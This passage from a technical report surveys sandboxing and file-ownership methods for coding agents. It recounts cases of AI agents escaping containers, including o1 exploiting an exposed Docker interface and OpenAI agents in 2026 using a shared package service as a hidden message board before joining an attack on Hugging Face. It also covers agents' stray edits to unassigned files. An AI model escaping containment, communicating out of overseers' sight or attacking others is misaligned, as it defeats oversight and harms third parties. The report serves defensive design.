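Vendors' documentation from 2026 shows three of the four levels in use for agents on a developer's machine or in the cloud. Anthropic uses gVisor for the fourth. The table draws on Docker's documentation, Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, and the Anthropic and OpenAI pages already mentioned.

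| Product | Boundary | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | A microVM for each sandbox | August 2026 |
| Cloudflare's agent sandbox | A container in its own virtual machine for each named agent | June 2026 |
| GitLab's remote agent jobs | Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime inside a Docker container | Undated (default image 0.0.6 and later) |
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | bubblewrap or Seatbelt around shell commands, if switched on | June 2026 |
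| Codex on a developer's machine | bubblewrap with a system-call filter, or Seatbelt | June 2026 |
| Codex in the cloud | Containers that OpenAI manages | June 2026 |
| Code execution in the claude.ai chat service | A gVisor container for each session | May 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | A full virtual machine | May 2026 |

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the two coding agents that run directly on a developer's machine, have the lightest isolation because they need the developer's tools and files to be useful. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode. Claude Code users have to turn theirs on, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Anthropic added the sandbox after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests, a sign that many had stopped reading them. It reports that the sandbox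 cut these requests by 84%.

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Cowork because it can't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe. In claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers, and gVisor protects those servers and isolates customers from each other.

Sandboxing tools can change quickly. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and a system-call filter to block network access. From version 0.115, it used bubblewrap and a filter instead. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker has extended its microVMs from the developer's machine to a hosted service.

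A strong boundary around an agent does not always separate it from other agents. Claude Code's sub-agents run in the same process as the main agent and use the same sandbox settings, so the sandbox does not keep two sub-agents out of each other's files. Codex includes the host's temporary folder in the writable workspace, so two sandboxed agents could clash over scratch files there. Cloudflare gives agents with different names separate sandboxes, but all users who talk to the same agent share one.

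GitLab's sandbox shows why developers leave the temporary folder writable. It originally allowed writes only to the project folder and one subfolder of /tmp. Models kept trying to put scratch files and copies of repositories directly in /tmp, and when that failed, they put the copies in the project folder. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposes making all of /tmp writable and moving the sandbox's own settings to a folder where the agent cannot write. These jobs run in a container, so their /tmp may not be the one other jobs use.

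Most of this evidence comes from vendors, and some of their claims are too broad. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* says a sandbox has no path back to the host, but the directly mounted project folder is one. An agent can change a build script there, and the developer may later run that script outside the sandbox. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account of its three products as an exception.

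### No process isolation inside the context

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026) that agents have no equivalent of process isolation within the model's context, the one place containers do not reach. An operating system gives each process its own memory. If a script runs several programs in turn, one of them can read a secret file without exposing its contents to the next, because the programs exchange only what the script passes between them.

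A container around an agent cannot separate the results of the agent's tool calls from one another, because they all go into the same context, which is part of one program's data. Suppose the agent reads a private calendar, looks up the weather on a website and then writes an email. The calendar entries are still in the context when the model composes the email, even if the email has nothing to do with them. Any hostile instructions on the weather site are there too, and can influence what the agent does next.

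Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that handle general tasks such as email and scheduling: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They found that none of the four deliberately isolates tool results. Even NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic, mixes all tool results in one context.

The researchers excluded coding agents, reasoning that these run in more tightly controlled environments. The point about shared context still applies to coding agents, since the Codex loop that Bolin describes also collects all tool results in one context.

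Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, labelling text by its origin, and cleaning a tool's output before another tool receives it. They consider this feasible, but separate contexts make it harder to combine information from different sources, which is largely what makes an agent useful. If the email step cannot see the calendar, something has to decide which entries to pass on, and a hostile instruction may be passed along with them.

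Sub-agents partly provide this separation, since each has its own context. Anthropic describes having a sub-agent read untrusted material and return only structured facts to the main agent. It also warns that the main agent may trust the sub-agent's report more than the raw material, which would give an attacker who can influence the report a new way to attack the main agent.

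## How well have sandbox boundaries held in practice?

Reported sandbox failures have four main causes: the sandbox never started, its settings allowed too much, the container software or the kernel had a flaw, or a shared service connected agents that should have been separate. The evidence comes mostly from single incidents and laboratory tests, which show how boundaries fail but not how often.

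### A sandbox that never started

GitLab uses Sandbox Runtime inside the containers of its remote agent jobs. The runtime has to create its own user and mount namespaces, which some machines don't permit the job to do. A project's custom container image may also lack the runtime. GitLab says that in both cases the job still runs, without the sandbox, and logs a warning.

The job also loses its network rules, because the sandbox enforces them. Even if an administrator approved only a few domains, the unprotected job can contact any address its machine can reach. If the job finishes normally, nobody has much reason to open the log and find the warning.

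A system fails open if it continues the work without a protection that is unavailable, and fails closed if it stops the work. GitLab chose to fail open so that jobs would keep running, and Anthropic made the same choice for Claude Code's default settings.

When a sandbox is compulsory, a fault in it can stop agents from working. On 3 June 2026, a change to GitLab's default configuration made agent jobs depend on a type of connection that the sandbox's network proxy did not support. New projects and others using the default set-up could not start any agent jobs while sandboxing was on, according to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026). The fallback did not help, apparently because the sandbox had started correctly.

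GitLab now lets customers fail closed with the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which stops the job with an error. An administrator or the owner of a top-level group of projects can turn it on, and individual projects cannot turn it off.

GitLab says this setting cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image or set-up script. The setting checks that the job has a command called `srt`, the name of the Sandbox Runtime program, but such a project controls which program has that name. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting network traffic from outside the job, for example with a firewall on the machine that runs them, which works whether or not the sandbox starts.

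### A boundary with too many openings

A sandbox can start correctly and still leave a way out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's testing of its o1 model in 2024. During a security exercise, the model found a Docker control interface that a configuration error had left exposed, and used it to start containers and read protected files. This did not require a flaw in Docker, since anyone who controls the engine can do these things. This kind of error can be fixed by closing the interface and removing any privileges the agent does not need.

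Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built a set of escape tests in which each container ran inside a virtual machine, so that an agent that escaped would still be confined. During development, models found four unintended routes to the goal, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. The researchers replaced the default keys, disabled password login and removed kernel features the tests did not need. They were specialists who expected the models to look for weaknesses, so developers with less experience of containment probably leave similar openings.

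A list of approved network addresses can also allow too much. GitLab offers a ready-made list of more than 100 domains, including package registries, code-hosting sites and cloud storage. Software builds often download files from these sites, but many of the sites also accept uploads. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could use it to send data out. A project can instead approve only the domains it needs.

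File permissions cause similar problems. The agent in GitLab's sandbox could once overwrite the sandbox's settings, which GitLab now keeps in a write-protected folder. InfoQ (2026) describes several attacks on coding agents in which the agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files or settings that a trusted program outside, with greater privileges, later used. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. A stronger container would not prevent it, because the agent had permission to make the change.

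### Flaws in container software and the kernel

Even a carefully configured container depends on the software that creates it. Docker and Kubernetes use a low-level program called runc to start containers. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws in runc that could let a malicious container break out to the host.

GCVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, classifies one of the three, CVE-2025-52881, as a "race condition enabling link following". In this class of error, a program checks where a path leads, but a symbolic link (a file that redirects a program to another path) changes before the program uses the path. The program then acts on a file that it never checked.

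This is a check-then-act error, like when two agents both found the same test server free, but here it affected runc, the software that was supposed to keep programs apart. As a result, runc could write to the wrong files in /proc, which gives access to many kernel settings as well as the list of processes.

The developers of runc fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 (a test release). Anyone running an earlier version in one of these series needs to update. Sarai had sent the advisory to a security mailing list on 16 October 2025, nearly three weeks before he published it, and some vendors received an early version of the fix. According to the release notes in Debian's *runc v1.2.8*, that early version lacked two patches for faults that the developers found late. Vendors who had installed it had to update again.

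GCVE's record lists no known use of the flaw by attackers but rates its possible technical impact as total. SecurityWeek reports that the attacks depend on starting containers with custom mount settings. An agent that can configure and start its own containers is therefore a greater risk than one confined to a container someone else set up.

In July 2026, agents escaped from a container in OpenAI's research environment by exploiting a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, according to OpenAI's technical report on its Hugging Face incident, published that August. They took control of the host machine, from which they could reach connected systems. An up-to-date kernel would presumably not have had the flaw. OpenAI rebuilt the affected machines and now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

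A failed escape attempt can still cause damage. In longer runs of their tests, Marchand and colleagues found that models sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine around it. Any other agents running in that virtual machine would have stopped too.

### A shared service that connected separate agents

The kernel escape came late in a larger incident, which began with a service that many sandboxes shared. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack vulnerable software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

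The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted for them. According to METR, Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed what others were downloading, realized that other agents were present, and began leaving messages in the service. This required only the basic permissions for installing packages. Agents later used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

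The package service connected agents whose containers were otherwise separate, as a shared folder or database would. This connection was easy to overlook because the service is meant to supply files, and people don't usually think of installing a package as sending a message.

The network controls around the sandbox also held until an agent exploited the package service, Artifactory. On 9 July, the agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's controls blocked the connection. It then reached the internet through Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages.

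OpenAI had already tried to repair the service once. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes there since May, using a login that OpenAI had given to many sandboxes. In late June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which also deleted the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. The repair changed how agents gained access, but they could all still leave messages in the same place.

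After the attack, OpenAI made broader changes:

- It removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran.
- It required a microVM for every job in that environment.
- It added two independent layers of network control for high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one across the surrounding cluster, so that breaking one would not open the way out.
- It began to isolate, restrict or replace other services that these jobs could still reach.

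Removing the service closed the message board, which microVMs alone would have left open. The controls on other shared services are meant to prevent another message board.

OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made in hindsight.

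The agents were meant to share nothing, but after containment failed and they came into contact, they began to interfere with each other's work. One complained on the message board that another agent's constant output was blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

At least one other company's boundary appears to have held. The agents took control of a customer's container on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal told OpenAI that its platform and the isolation between customers had not been compromised.

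The test conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often ordinary coding agents would behave this way. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the main model was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent. Many agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

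METR's figures are also approximate, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

However, the arrangement that failed is common. GitLab argues that any system running code behind a list of approved addresses is set up the same way, including hosted sandboxes and the machines that run automated tests. GitLab has a commercial interest, but the comparison is fair, because coding agents regularly need to install packages, and companies that want to keep them off the open internet often give them a shared package service.

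### Is a shared kernel an acceptable boundary?

Security specialists disagree about whether containers that share the host's kernel are strong enough for agents. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that ordinary containers are generally not a strong boundary on their own. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and privileges. Marchand and colleagues also recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

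Alex Zenla, founder of Edera, makes the same case more forcefully in an interview with LinuxInsider. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so this is a vendor's claim. Zenla points out that one serious kernel flaw can defeat all of a container's restrictions at once. If a cloud service runs thousands of customers' sessions on shared kernels, any customer could attack the others. A single escape could expose the passwords and data of everyone on the same machine.

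Zenla also claims that an agent asked to break out of a container can find bugs that let it escape. She cites SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests by Marchand and colleagues that, according to LinuxInsider, put nine models through 18 escape scenarios. In the paper, first released in March 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, escaped in about half of their runs. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 and added in an update, escaped at least once in every scenario.

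These results do not establish Zenla's claim. The researchers put a known weakness into every scenario and told the models to escape, so the tests measure whether a model can find and use an existing weakness, not whether it can discover a new one in an up-to-date, well-configured container. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system. Claude Mythos Preview was also allowed 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests.

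The case for sharing a kernel is largely practical. Marchand and colleagues note that many open-source agents and tools for developers' own machines use ordinary Docker containers because these are fast and compatible with existing software. The weaknesses in the benchmark can also be fixed by configuring containers carefully, which removes exposed control interfaces and excessive privileges, and by promptly installing updates for known flaws in runc and the kernel. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply sandboxes for developers' machines that use the host's kernel. This shows that they consider the approach workable for customers, but it is not independent evidence of safety.

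Installing security updates promptly may not be enough against the most capable models. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used was public but recent, and they adapted an existing attack to the machine they were on. They also found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. These were not kernel flaws, but they make it harder to assume that agents can exploit only published weaknesses.

How much a separate kernel for each sandbox matters depends on who shares the machine. When two agents work for the same developer on one laptop, an exposed home folder or a powerful access token is usually a more immediate danger than an unknown kernel flaw, and an up-to-date container with few privileges is a reasonable boundary. A server that runs agents for different customers, or tests agents' ability to attack software, needs a separate kernel for each sandbox because one escape could affect everyone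 else on the machine.

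## Can each file be given to one agent?

Agents usually have to change the same project, even when each has its own kernel. Exclusive ownership divides the project's files among the agents in advance, so each file has one agent that may write to it and the others may only read it.

Li and colleagues reviewed 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could use sub-agents, and recorded 804 coordination failures. Concurrent writes were the largest group, with 213 cases (26.5%), and made up 62.9% of the failures in Codex runs. The main agent sometimes noticed an overwrite and repaired the damage, but the repair took extra work.

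### Instructed and enforced ownership

A developer can tell the agents which files each one owns, or have the system refuse any write by a non-owner. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* takes the first approach. It describes an experimental feature in which one Claude Code session leads several others, called teammates. The guide warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and it advises users to give each teammate a different set of files. For work on a single file, it recommends a single session or sub-agents.

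This division of files is only an instruction. Teammates normally start with the lead's permission mode, and the user cannot choose a different mode for each one at the start. If the lead skips permission checks, so do all the teammates. A user can restrict a teammate to certain tools, but this does not limit which files those tools may change.

Agents sometimes change files they were not asked to change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents on small jobs such as deleting a file or moving a function. The open-source agent OpenHands modified an unrelated file in 2% of these runs with GPT-5, 12.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.5% with Qwen-Coder-30B. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 1% of code-writing tasks. The models date from 2025 and the tests did not involve ownership rules, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often an agent would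 break such a rule.

Even a low rate of stray edits matters over many tasks. If an agent makes a stray edit in 1% of tasks, independently each time, the probability of at least one in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Do and colleagues argue that better prompts will not solve the problem, because the agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge. Their remedy, CODE-KIT, reduced misbehaviour of all kinds by 52% in one agent and 32% in another. But it combines new tools with written guidelines, so these figures do not show how much the tools alone contributed. Yang and colleagues similarly say that prompts about concurrency offer "limited and brittle guarantees".

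The operating system's ordinary file permissions can enforce the division of files between agents. Suppose the login agent and the search agent run under separate user accounts, login-agent and search-agent, which both belong to a group called agents. The developer's account is dev, and every file and folder below is assigned to the agents group.

| Path | Owner | Permission bits | Login agent | Search agent |
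|---|---|---|---|---|
| project/ | dev | rwxr-x--- | Read | Read |
| project/login/ | login-agent | rwxr-x--- | Read and write | Read |
| project/search/ | search-agent | rwxr-x--- | Read | Read and write |
| project/shared/ | dev | rwxr-x--- | Read | Read |
| project/CLAUDE.md | dev | rw-r----- | Read | Read |

The first three permission bits give the owner's rights, the next three the group's and the last three everyone else's. The letters stand for read, write and execute, and for a folder "execute" means the right to enter it. If the search agent tries to create a file in project/login/, the kernel returns an error because the agent's account has only the group's rights. The same happens if a test script tries, because the script runs under the search agent's account.

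Some details of Linux permissions can undo this protection. Permission to delete a file normally comes from its folder, so an agent that can write to a folder can delete a read-only file there and replace it. A file's owner can also change its permission bits, so the shared files have to belong to an account that neither agent uses. If both agents run under the developer's account, permission bits cannot distinguish them.

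Read-only mounts avoid the need for separate accounts. Each agent's container mounts the whole project read-only and then mounts that agent's own folder over it with write access.

The harness can also check the path in each tool call and block edits to other agents' files, which is easy to add but weaker. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs, but cannot monitor or control what happens once the call has started another program. An agent that may not edit a file directly could still run a script that edits it. NVIDIA therefore recommends operating-system controls, which cover every process in the sandbox.

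Two research systems use a separate service to manage file ownership. In one of them, *AgentRoom* (2026), an agent asks the service for a file, and the service refuses if another agent already holds it. Agents don't have to work out who owns what from each other's messages. But an agent that ignores a refusal may still change the file unless something also checks writes.

*Claim Plane* (2026) adds that check by having a trusted program, called a broker, carry out file operations for the agents. Permission to write does not include permission to delete or rename, and an agent may be allowed to add to a file but not to replace its contents. Before each operation, the broker checks that the agent's permission is still valid and the file is still the expected version. The broker can control only the changes that pass through it, so the agents must not also have direct write access.

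### How current systems divide the work

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system in which a manager agent assigns programming work to "engineer" agents. When the task is to complete a Python library, the manager first reads the import statements to find which files depend on which. It divides the work into at most as many groups as there are engineers, and files that depend on each other in a circle go to the same engineer. Each assignment names a file and the functions to write. If one file contains far more work than the others, the manager may divide its functions among several engineers.

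CAID marks some shared files as restricted and tells engineers not to commit changes to them. One example is `__init__.py`, which Python runs when it loads a package and which often lists what the package offers to other code. Almost any engineer who adds a feature might have a reason to edit it. This rule is another instruction, but each engineer works in a separate worktree. In Geng and Neubig's tests, separate worktrees did better than telling engineers who shared one folder to keep their work apart.

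Dividing the files creates the risk that a necessary file will have no owner. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code divided a Python package among five sub-agents but assigned its core module to none of them, and the finished package failed every official test. Missing owners accounted for only 16 of the 804 failures, but a single one can make a whole project fail.

The choice of which files to assign also matters. In two CAID runs on a small machine-learning library, the manager assigned the file autodiff.py in only one. That run passed 34.3% of the tests and the other passed 8.7%, while a single agent passed 17.4%. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference between the two runs to autodiff.py, because many of the tests depended on it, but two runs are weak evidence.

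MechMath, a system for mathematical research, relies more on enforcement (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, *MechMath Agent Team*, 2026). It gives every sub-agent its own directory. A sub-agent may read selected material from elsewhere, but file-system permissions prevent it from writing outside that directory. Its results stay protected after it finishes, so a later sub-agent cannot alter or delete them. The system can also store a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents, which reveals any change.

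Sub-agents in MechMath exchange work through files instead of conversation. One sub-agent might break a theorem into smaller claims and submit them in a report. The orchestrator then starts the next sub-agent and gives it only the claim it has to check. A result reaches other sub-agents only after it passes validation and the orchestrator approves it. Only the orchestrator writes to the task ledger, which lists each task's owner and status, so a sub-agent cannot mark its own unfinished work as complete.

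Cao and colleagues report that MechMath solved 11 mathematical problems in two months of internal use, but that total doesn't show what the separate directories contributed. The arrangement also suits mathematics better than most programming, because an agent can write the proof of a claim in a new file, while a coding agent often has to change existing files that other code depends on.

### What separate write sets guarantee

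Let W_A and W_B be the write sets of two agents, and R_A and R_B their read sets. If every file has one owner and both agents respect this, then

W_A ∩ W_B = ∅

which means that the write sets have no file in common. Neither agent can overwrite the other's changes, so lost updates between them are impossible. The write sets must include everything the agents' commands change, however. A program that reformats the code may rewrite files throughout the project, even if the agent that started it meant to change only one. Enforced ownership turns that accident into an error message.

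For the order of the agents' actions not to matter at all, two more conditions have to hold:

R_A ∩ W_B = ∅ and R_B ∩ W_A = ∅

To avoid stale reads, neither agent may read anything that the other changes, and file ownership does not ensure this. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the bug is in reads, while partitioning constrains only writes. In the earlier example of the renamed function, the two agents wrote to different files, so both would have obeyed a strict ownership rule and the new code would still have failed. The two agents in the Kubernetes collision also had separate write sets.

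The paper adds that the files each agent will change must be known before the work starts, which is often impossible because agents discover what they need to change as they go. An agent that starts on the login page may find the fault in a file assigned to another agent.

File ownership can make a change across several files harder. An agent that owns only utils.py can rename a function there but cannot update the calls in other agents' files. It has to ask each owner to update its calls, or keep the old name working until they do.

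A timely message to the other owners can help. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) gives a similar renaming example in which an agent learns the new name before it writes its call. It uses that name, and the combined code passes its test. But the renaming agent has to know which agents to tell.

### Would fixed interfaces prevent stale reads?

One argument for ownership is that agents do not need to read each other's unfinished code if they agree on interfaces first. An interface specifies how one part of a program may use another, for example by giving a function's name, inputs and return value. If the interface stays the same, the owner can rewrite the code behind it without affecting the other agents.

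Agents working separately can write incompatible code if they haven't agreed on what each function takes and returns. Li and colleagues describe a Kimi Code run in which one sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a whole number, while the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests were written for different inputs from those the functions accepted. The first combined test run produced nine failures, which the main agent had to sort out. When necessary, CAID's manager reduces this risk by committing stubs (functions with a name and inputs but no working code) before the engineers start.

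The agents have to agree on more than names and inputs. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compared one agent writing a whole Python class, a unit of code that combines data with functions, with two agents writing separate parts of it. The pair did worse even when both could see the code that sets up the class's data. Coordination accounted for 15.7 to 19.8 percentage points of the gap, and another 11.2 to 15.3 came from the pair lacking information that the single agent had. When another agent merged the parts using the full specification, the results matched the single agent's.

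*The Specification Gap* recommends that specifications state how the code stores its data as well as what it should do. The penalty may be a different size in ordinary projects, because the prompts deliberately steered the agents towards different structures and the study used only two models, both from Anthropic. But the experiment gives the defence some support, since a fuller agreement removed the penalty.

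Fixed interfaces cannot prevent every stale read. In the earlier example of changed service addresses, the configuration file could have kept the same format while the addresses in it changed. Agents may also discover during the work that the agreed interface is wrong, and changing it leaves every agent that relied on the old version out of date. Interfaces work best when the project already has stable ones, or when one agent can finish them before the others start.

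### Files without a natural owner

Some files resist division because nearly every new feature affects them:

- A dependency manifest, such as Cargo.toml for programs in the Rust language, lists the libraries that a program needs.
- A lock file records the exact version of each library. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with locks between agents.
- A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. Projects run their migrations in a fixed order.
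- Shared types define the form of data that several parts of a program exchange, such as the fields in a user's account record.

In one Codex run that Li and colleagues examined, the main agent had already built a working Rust program when a sub-agent replaced the main source file and Cargo.toml with versions that assumed a different layout. The main agent noticed and had to reconcile the two designs, and the program eventually passed its test.

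Migrations can clash even when no two agents write to the same file. If the latest migration is number 41, two agents might each create a number 42 under a different file name, leaving the project with two scripts for the same place in the sequence.

One remedy is to let a single integrating agent make all changes to shared files. The login and search agents each request the libraries they need. The integrating agent adds both to the manifest, runs the package manager once to produce a new lock file, and tests the result. It can number the migrations in the same way. *ATM* (2026) goes further by making the rights to write files and use Git exclusive, while letting agents read, review or test in parallel.

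The integrating agent can become a bottleneck, and it needs complete instructions. In another Kimi Code run, the sub-agent responsible for the package files didn't know the task required changes to the list of exports in `__init__.py`, so it returned the file unchanged, although the package still passed its tests.

The other remedy is to put the tasks in order. One agent finishes the shared types before the agents that use them begin. The system in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) gives each agent a group of closely related files and treats every file as a task. A task becomes available as soon as the files it depends on are complete, so agents don't wait for unrelated work. If a test fails at the end, a lead agent uses the record of file ownership to send the repair to the right agent.

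Ordering also prevents some stale reads, because the later agent reads the finished version. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested a planner that gave concurrent tasks separate files and merged each piece of work before the work that depended on it. In deterministic tests, the planner raised clean integrations from one in nine to nine in nine. In trials with live agents, one agent's change broke an interface that another used. The agents never handled this change successfully without coordination, or with a system that only detected conflicts afterwards. With the planner, frontier models succeeded 100% of the time and a small model 60%.

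The live agents kept to their assigned files although nothing forced them to. But people had told the planner in advance which files each task would affect, and Lyu and colleagues say this information is often unavailable. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a good plan helps than that an agent can produce one.

Claude Code's agent teams also support ordering, since an agent cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Anthropic notes that agents sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on them until someone updates the status.

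### Files no working agent should own

An agent doing ordinary project work should not be able to change the files that control agents. These include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, settings that list approved commands, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events), skills, and the configuration of tool servers.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory: blocking writes to these files, blocking writes outside the project, and limiting network access. The team mainly worries that an attacker's hidden instructions could lead an agent to add a command to a hook. Hooks and the commands that start tool servers often run outside the sandbox, so this is another case of the "trust handoff" flaw. If someone commits the altered hook to the repository, it can affect everyone who later copies the project.

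An edit to an instruction file can change how other agents behave without running any code. Claude Code teammates load CLAUDE.md when they start, so one agent's edit can affect every teammate that starts afterwards. Even without an attacker, an agent might add a rule that helps with its own task, such as "skip the slow tests", and later agents would follow it too.

NVIDIA says the agent should not be able to make these changes even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit the files by hand. This is inconvenient when the task is to set up a hook, but it avoids relying on a person who has grown used to approving requests without reading them.

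The rule applies to files anywhere, including inside the project. The permission layout above protects the main CLAUDE.md because the developer owns both the file and its folder. It would not stop the login agent from creating another instruction file in its own folder, since permission bits cannot forbid a particular file name. The sandbox would need a separate rule to block such names.

Some files mix configuration with ordinary project content. An agent may have good reason to change the list of libraries in a JavaScript project's package.json, but that file can also contain commands that run when someone installs the project. If an integrating agent edits the file, a person should review the change before anyone installs the project outside a sandbox.

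## What happens when agents lock tasks or files?

Exclusive ownership requires someone to know in advance which agent will need which file. With locks, agents can claim files as they work. Developers often build locks from ordinary files, an approach that is simple to set up but error-prone.

### Taking a lock in one step

Suppose the login agent and the search agent guard their project's only test server with a file named server.lock. Before using the server, an agent checks for the file and creates it if it doesn't exist, then deletes it when finished. The login agent checks at 10:00 and finds nothing. The search agent checks at 10:01 and also finds nothing, because the login agent doesn't create the file until 10:02. Both agents then write the file and start testing, so the lock has the same check-then-act error it was supposed to prevent.

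Agents can take a lock safely with an atomic operation, which other programs can neither interrupt nor see half finished. Creating a folder is atomic. If two agents both run `mkdir server.lock`, the kernel creates the folder for the first request it handles and returns an error to the other, which shows that the lock is taken.

In UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents*, a script uses this method for whole tasks. It tries to create a folder named after the task. If that works, it starts an agent in a new worktree; otherwise, it picks another task. When the agent finishes, the script moves the folder to a list of completed tasks.

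Exclusive file creation does the same job with a file. According to Debian's manual for the system call that opens files, a program that combines the options O_CREAT and O_EXCL gets an error if the file already exists. An agent's editing tool may write the file without these options, in which case the second agent's lock replaces the first agent's and both agents go ahead.

Both methods need a folder that all the agents can access. Agents in separate containers with private file systems would each create their own server.lock and never find the others'.

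### Locks that outlast their holders

A lock file is an advisory lock, which works only if everyone asks for the lock before acting. An agent that ignores server.lock can still install its code on the test server. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) explains why Google chose advisory locks for Chubby, the service that coordinated many of its data-centre programs. One reason was that Google's developers already wrote checks into their programs to confirm that they held the right lock. Advisory locks are riskier for agents because an agent decides afresh each time whether to check.

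A lock is stale when its holder has crashed or moved on to other work without releasing it. If the login agent's process dies during a test, server.lock stays on the disk and the search agent waits forever. Another agent can't safely delete the file just because it is old, since the holder may only be slow.

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it, usually by sending a heartbeat, a regular message showing that the holder is still running. In Chubby, each renewal extended the lease by 12 seconds by default. A model that spends three minutes on its next step can't send a message every few seconds, so the harness would have to do it. But the harness's heartbeat shows only that the harness is running. If the model finishes with the file but doesn't release the lock, the harness will keep renewing the lease.

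Leases also introduce the danger that a holder may still write after its lease has run out. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes this problem and the usual remedy, a fencing token, which is a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lock. The holder must send this number with every write.

| Step | First client | Second client | Storage service |
|---|---|---|---|
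| 1 | Gets the lease and token 33 | | |
| 2 | Pauses until after the lease expires | | |
| 3 | | Gets the lease and token 34 | |
| 4 | | Writes with token 34 | Accepts the write and remembers 34 |
| 5 | Resumes and writes with token 33 | | Rejects the write, because 33 is lower than 34 |

Without the tokens, the write in step 5 would replace the second client's work. The first client can't prevent this by checking its lease just before writing, because it may pause between the check and the write.

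Kleppmann was writing about ordinary programs, which can, in rare cases, pause for minutes to reclaim unused memory. For an agent, a pause that long between two tool calls is normal. A lease short enough to clear stale locks quickly will therefore often expire while a healthy agent is still working.

The token works only if whatever stores the data checks it. An ordinary file system doesn't, so agents that edit files would have to send their changes through a program that does, such as the broker in *Claim Plane*. Chubby offered a weaker safeguard for services that could not check tokens. After a lock holder failed, it kept the lock unavailable for up to a minute so that any delayed writes could arrive first, but an agent can easily take longer than that to send its next write.

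### Deadlock

With two or more locks, agents can also block each other permanently. For example, the login agent might hold the lock on the file of page addresses and be waiting for the shared types, while the search agent holds the lock on the shared types and is waiting for the page addresses. Neither can continue until the other releases its lock. This is a deadlock, a circle of agents in which each waits for a lock that the next one holds. Deadlocks can't form if all agents take their locks in the same fixed order.

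*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured how often language models get into this position. It used a classic puzzle in which five diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At every step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down or wait.

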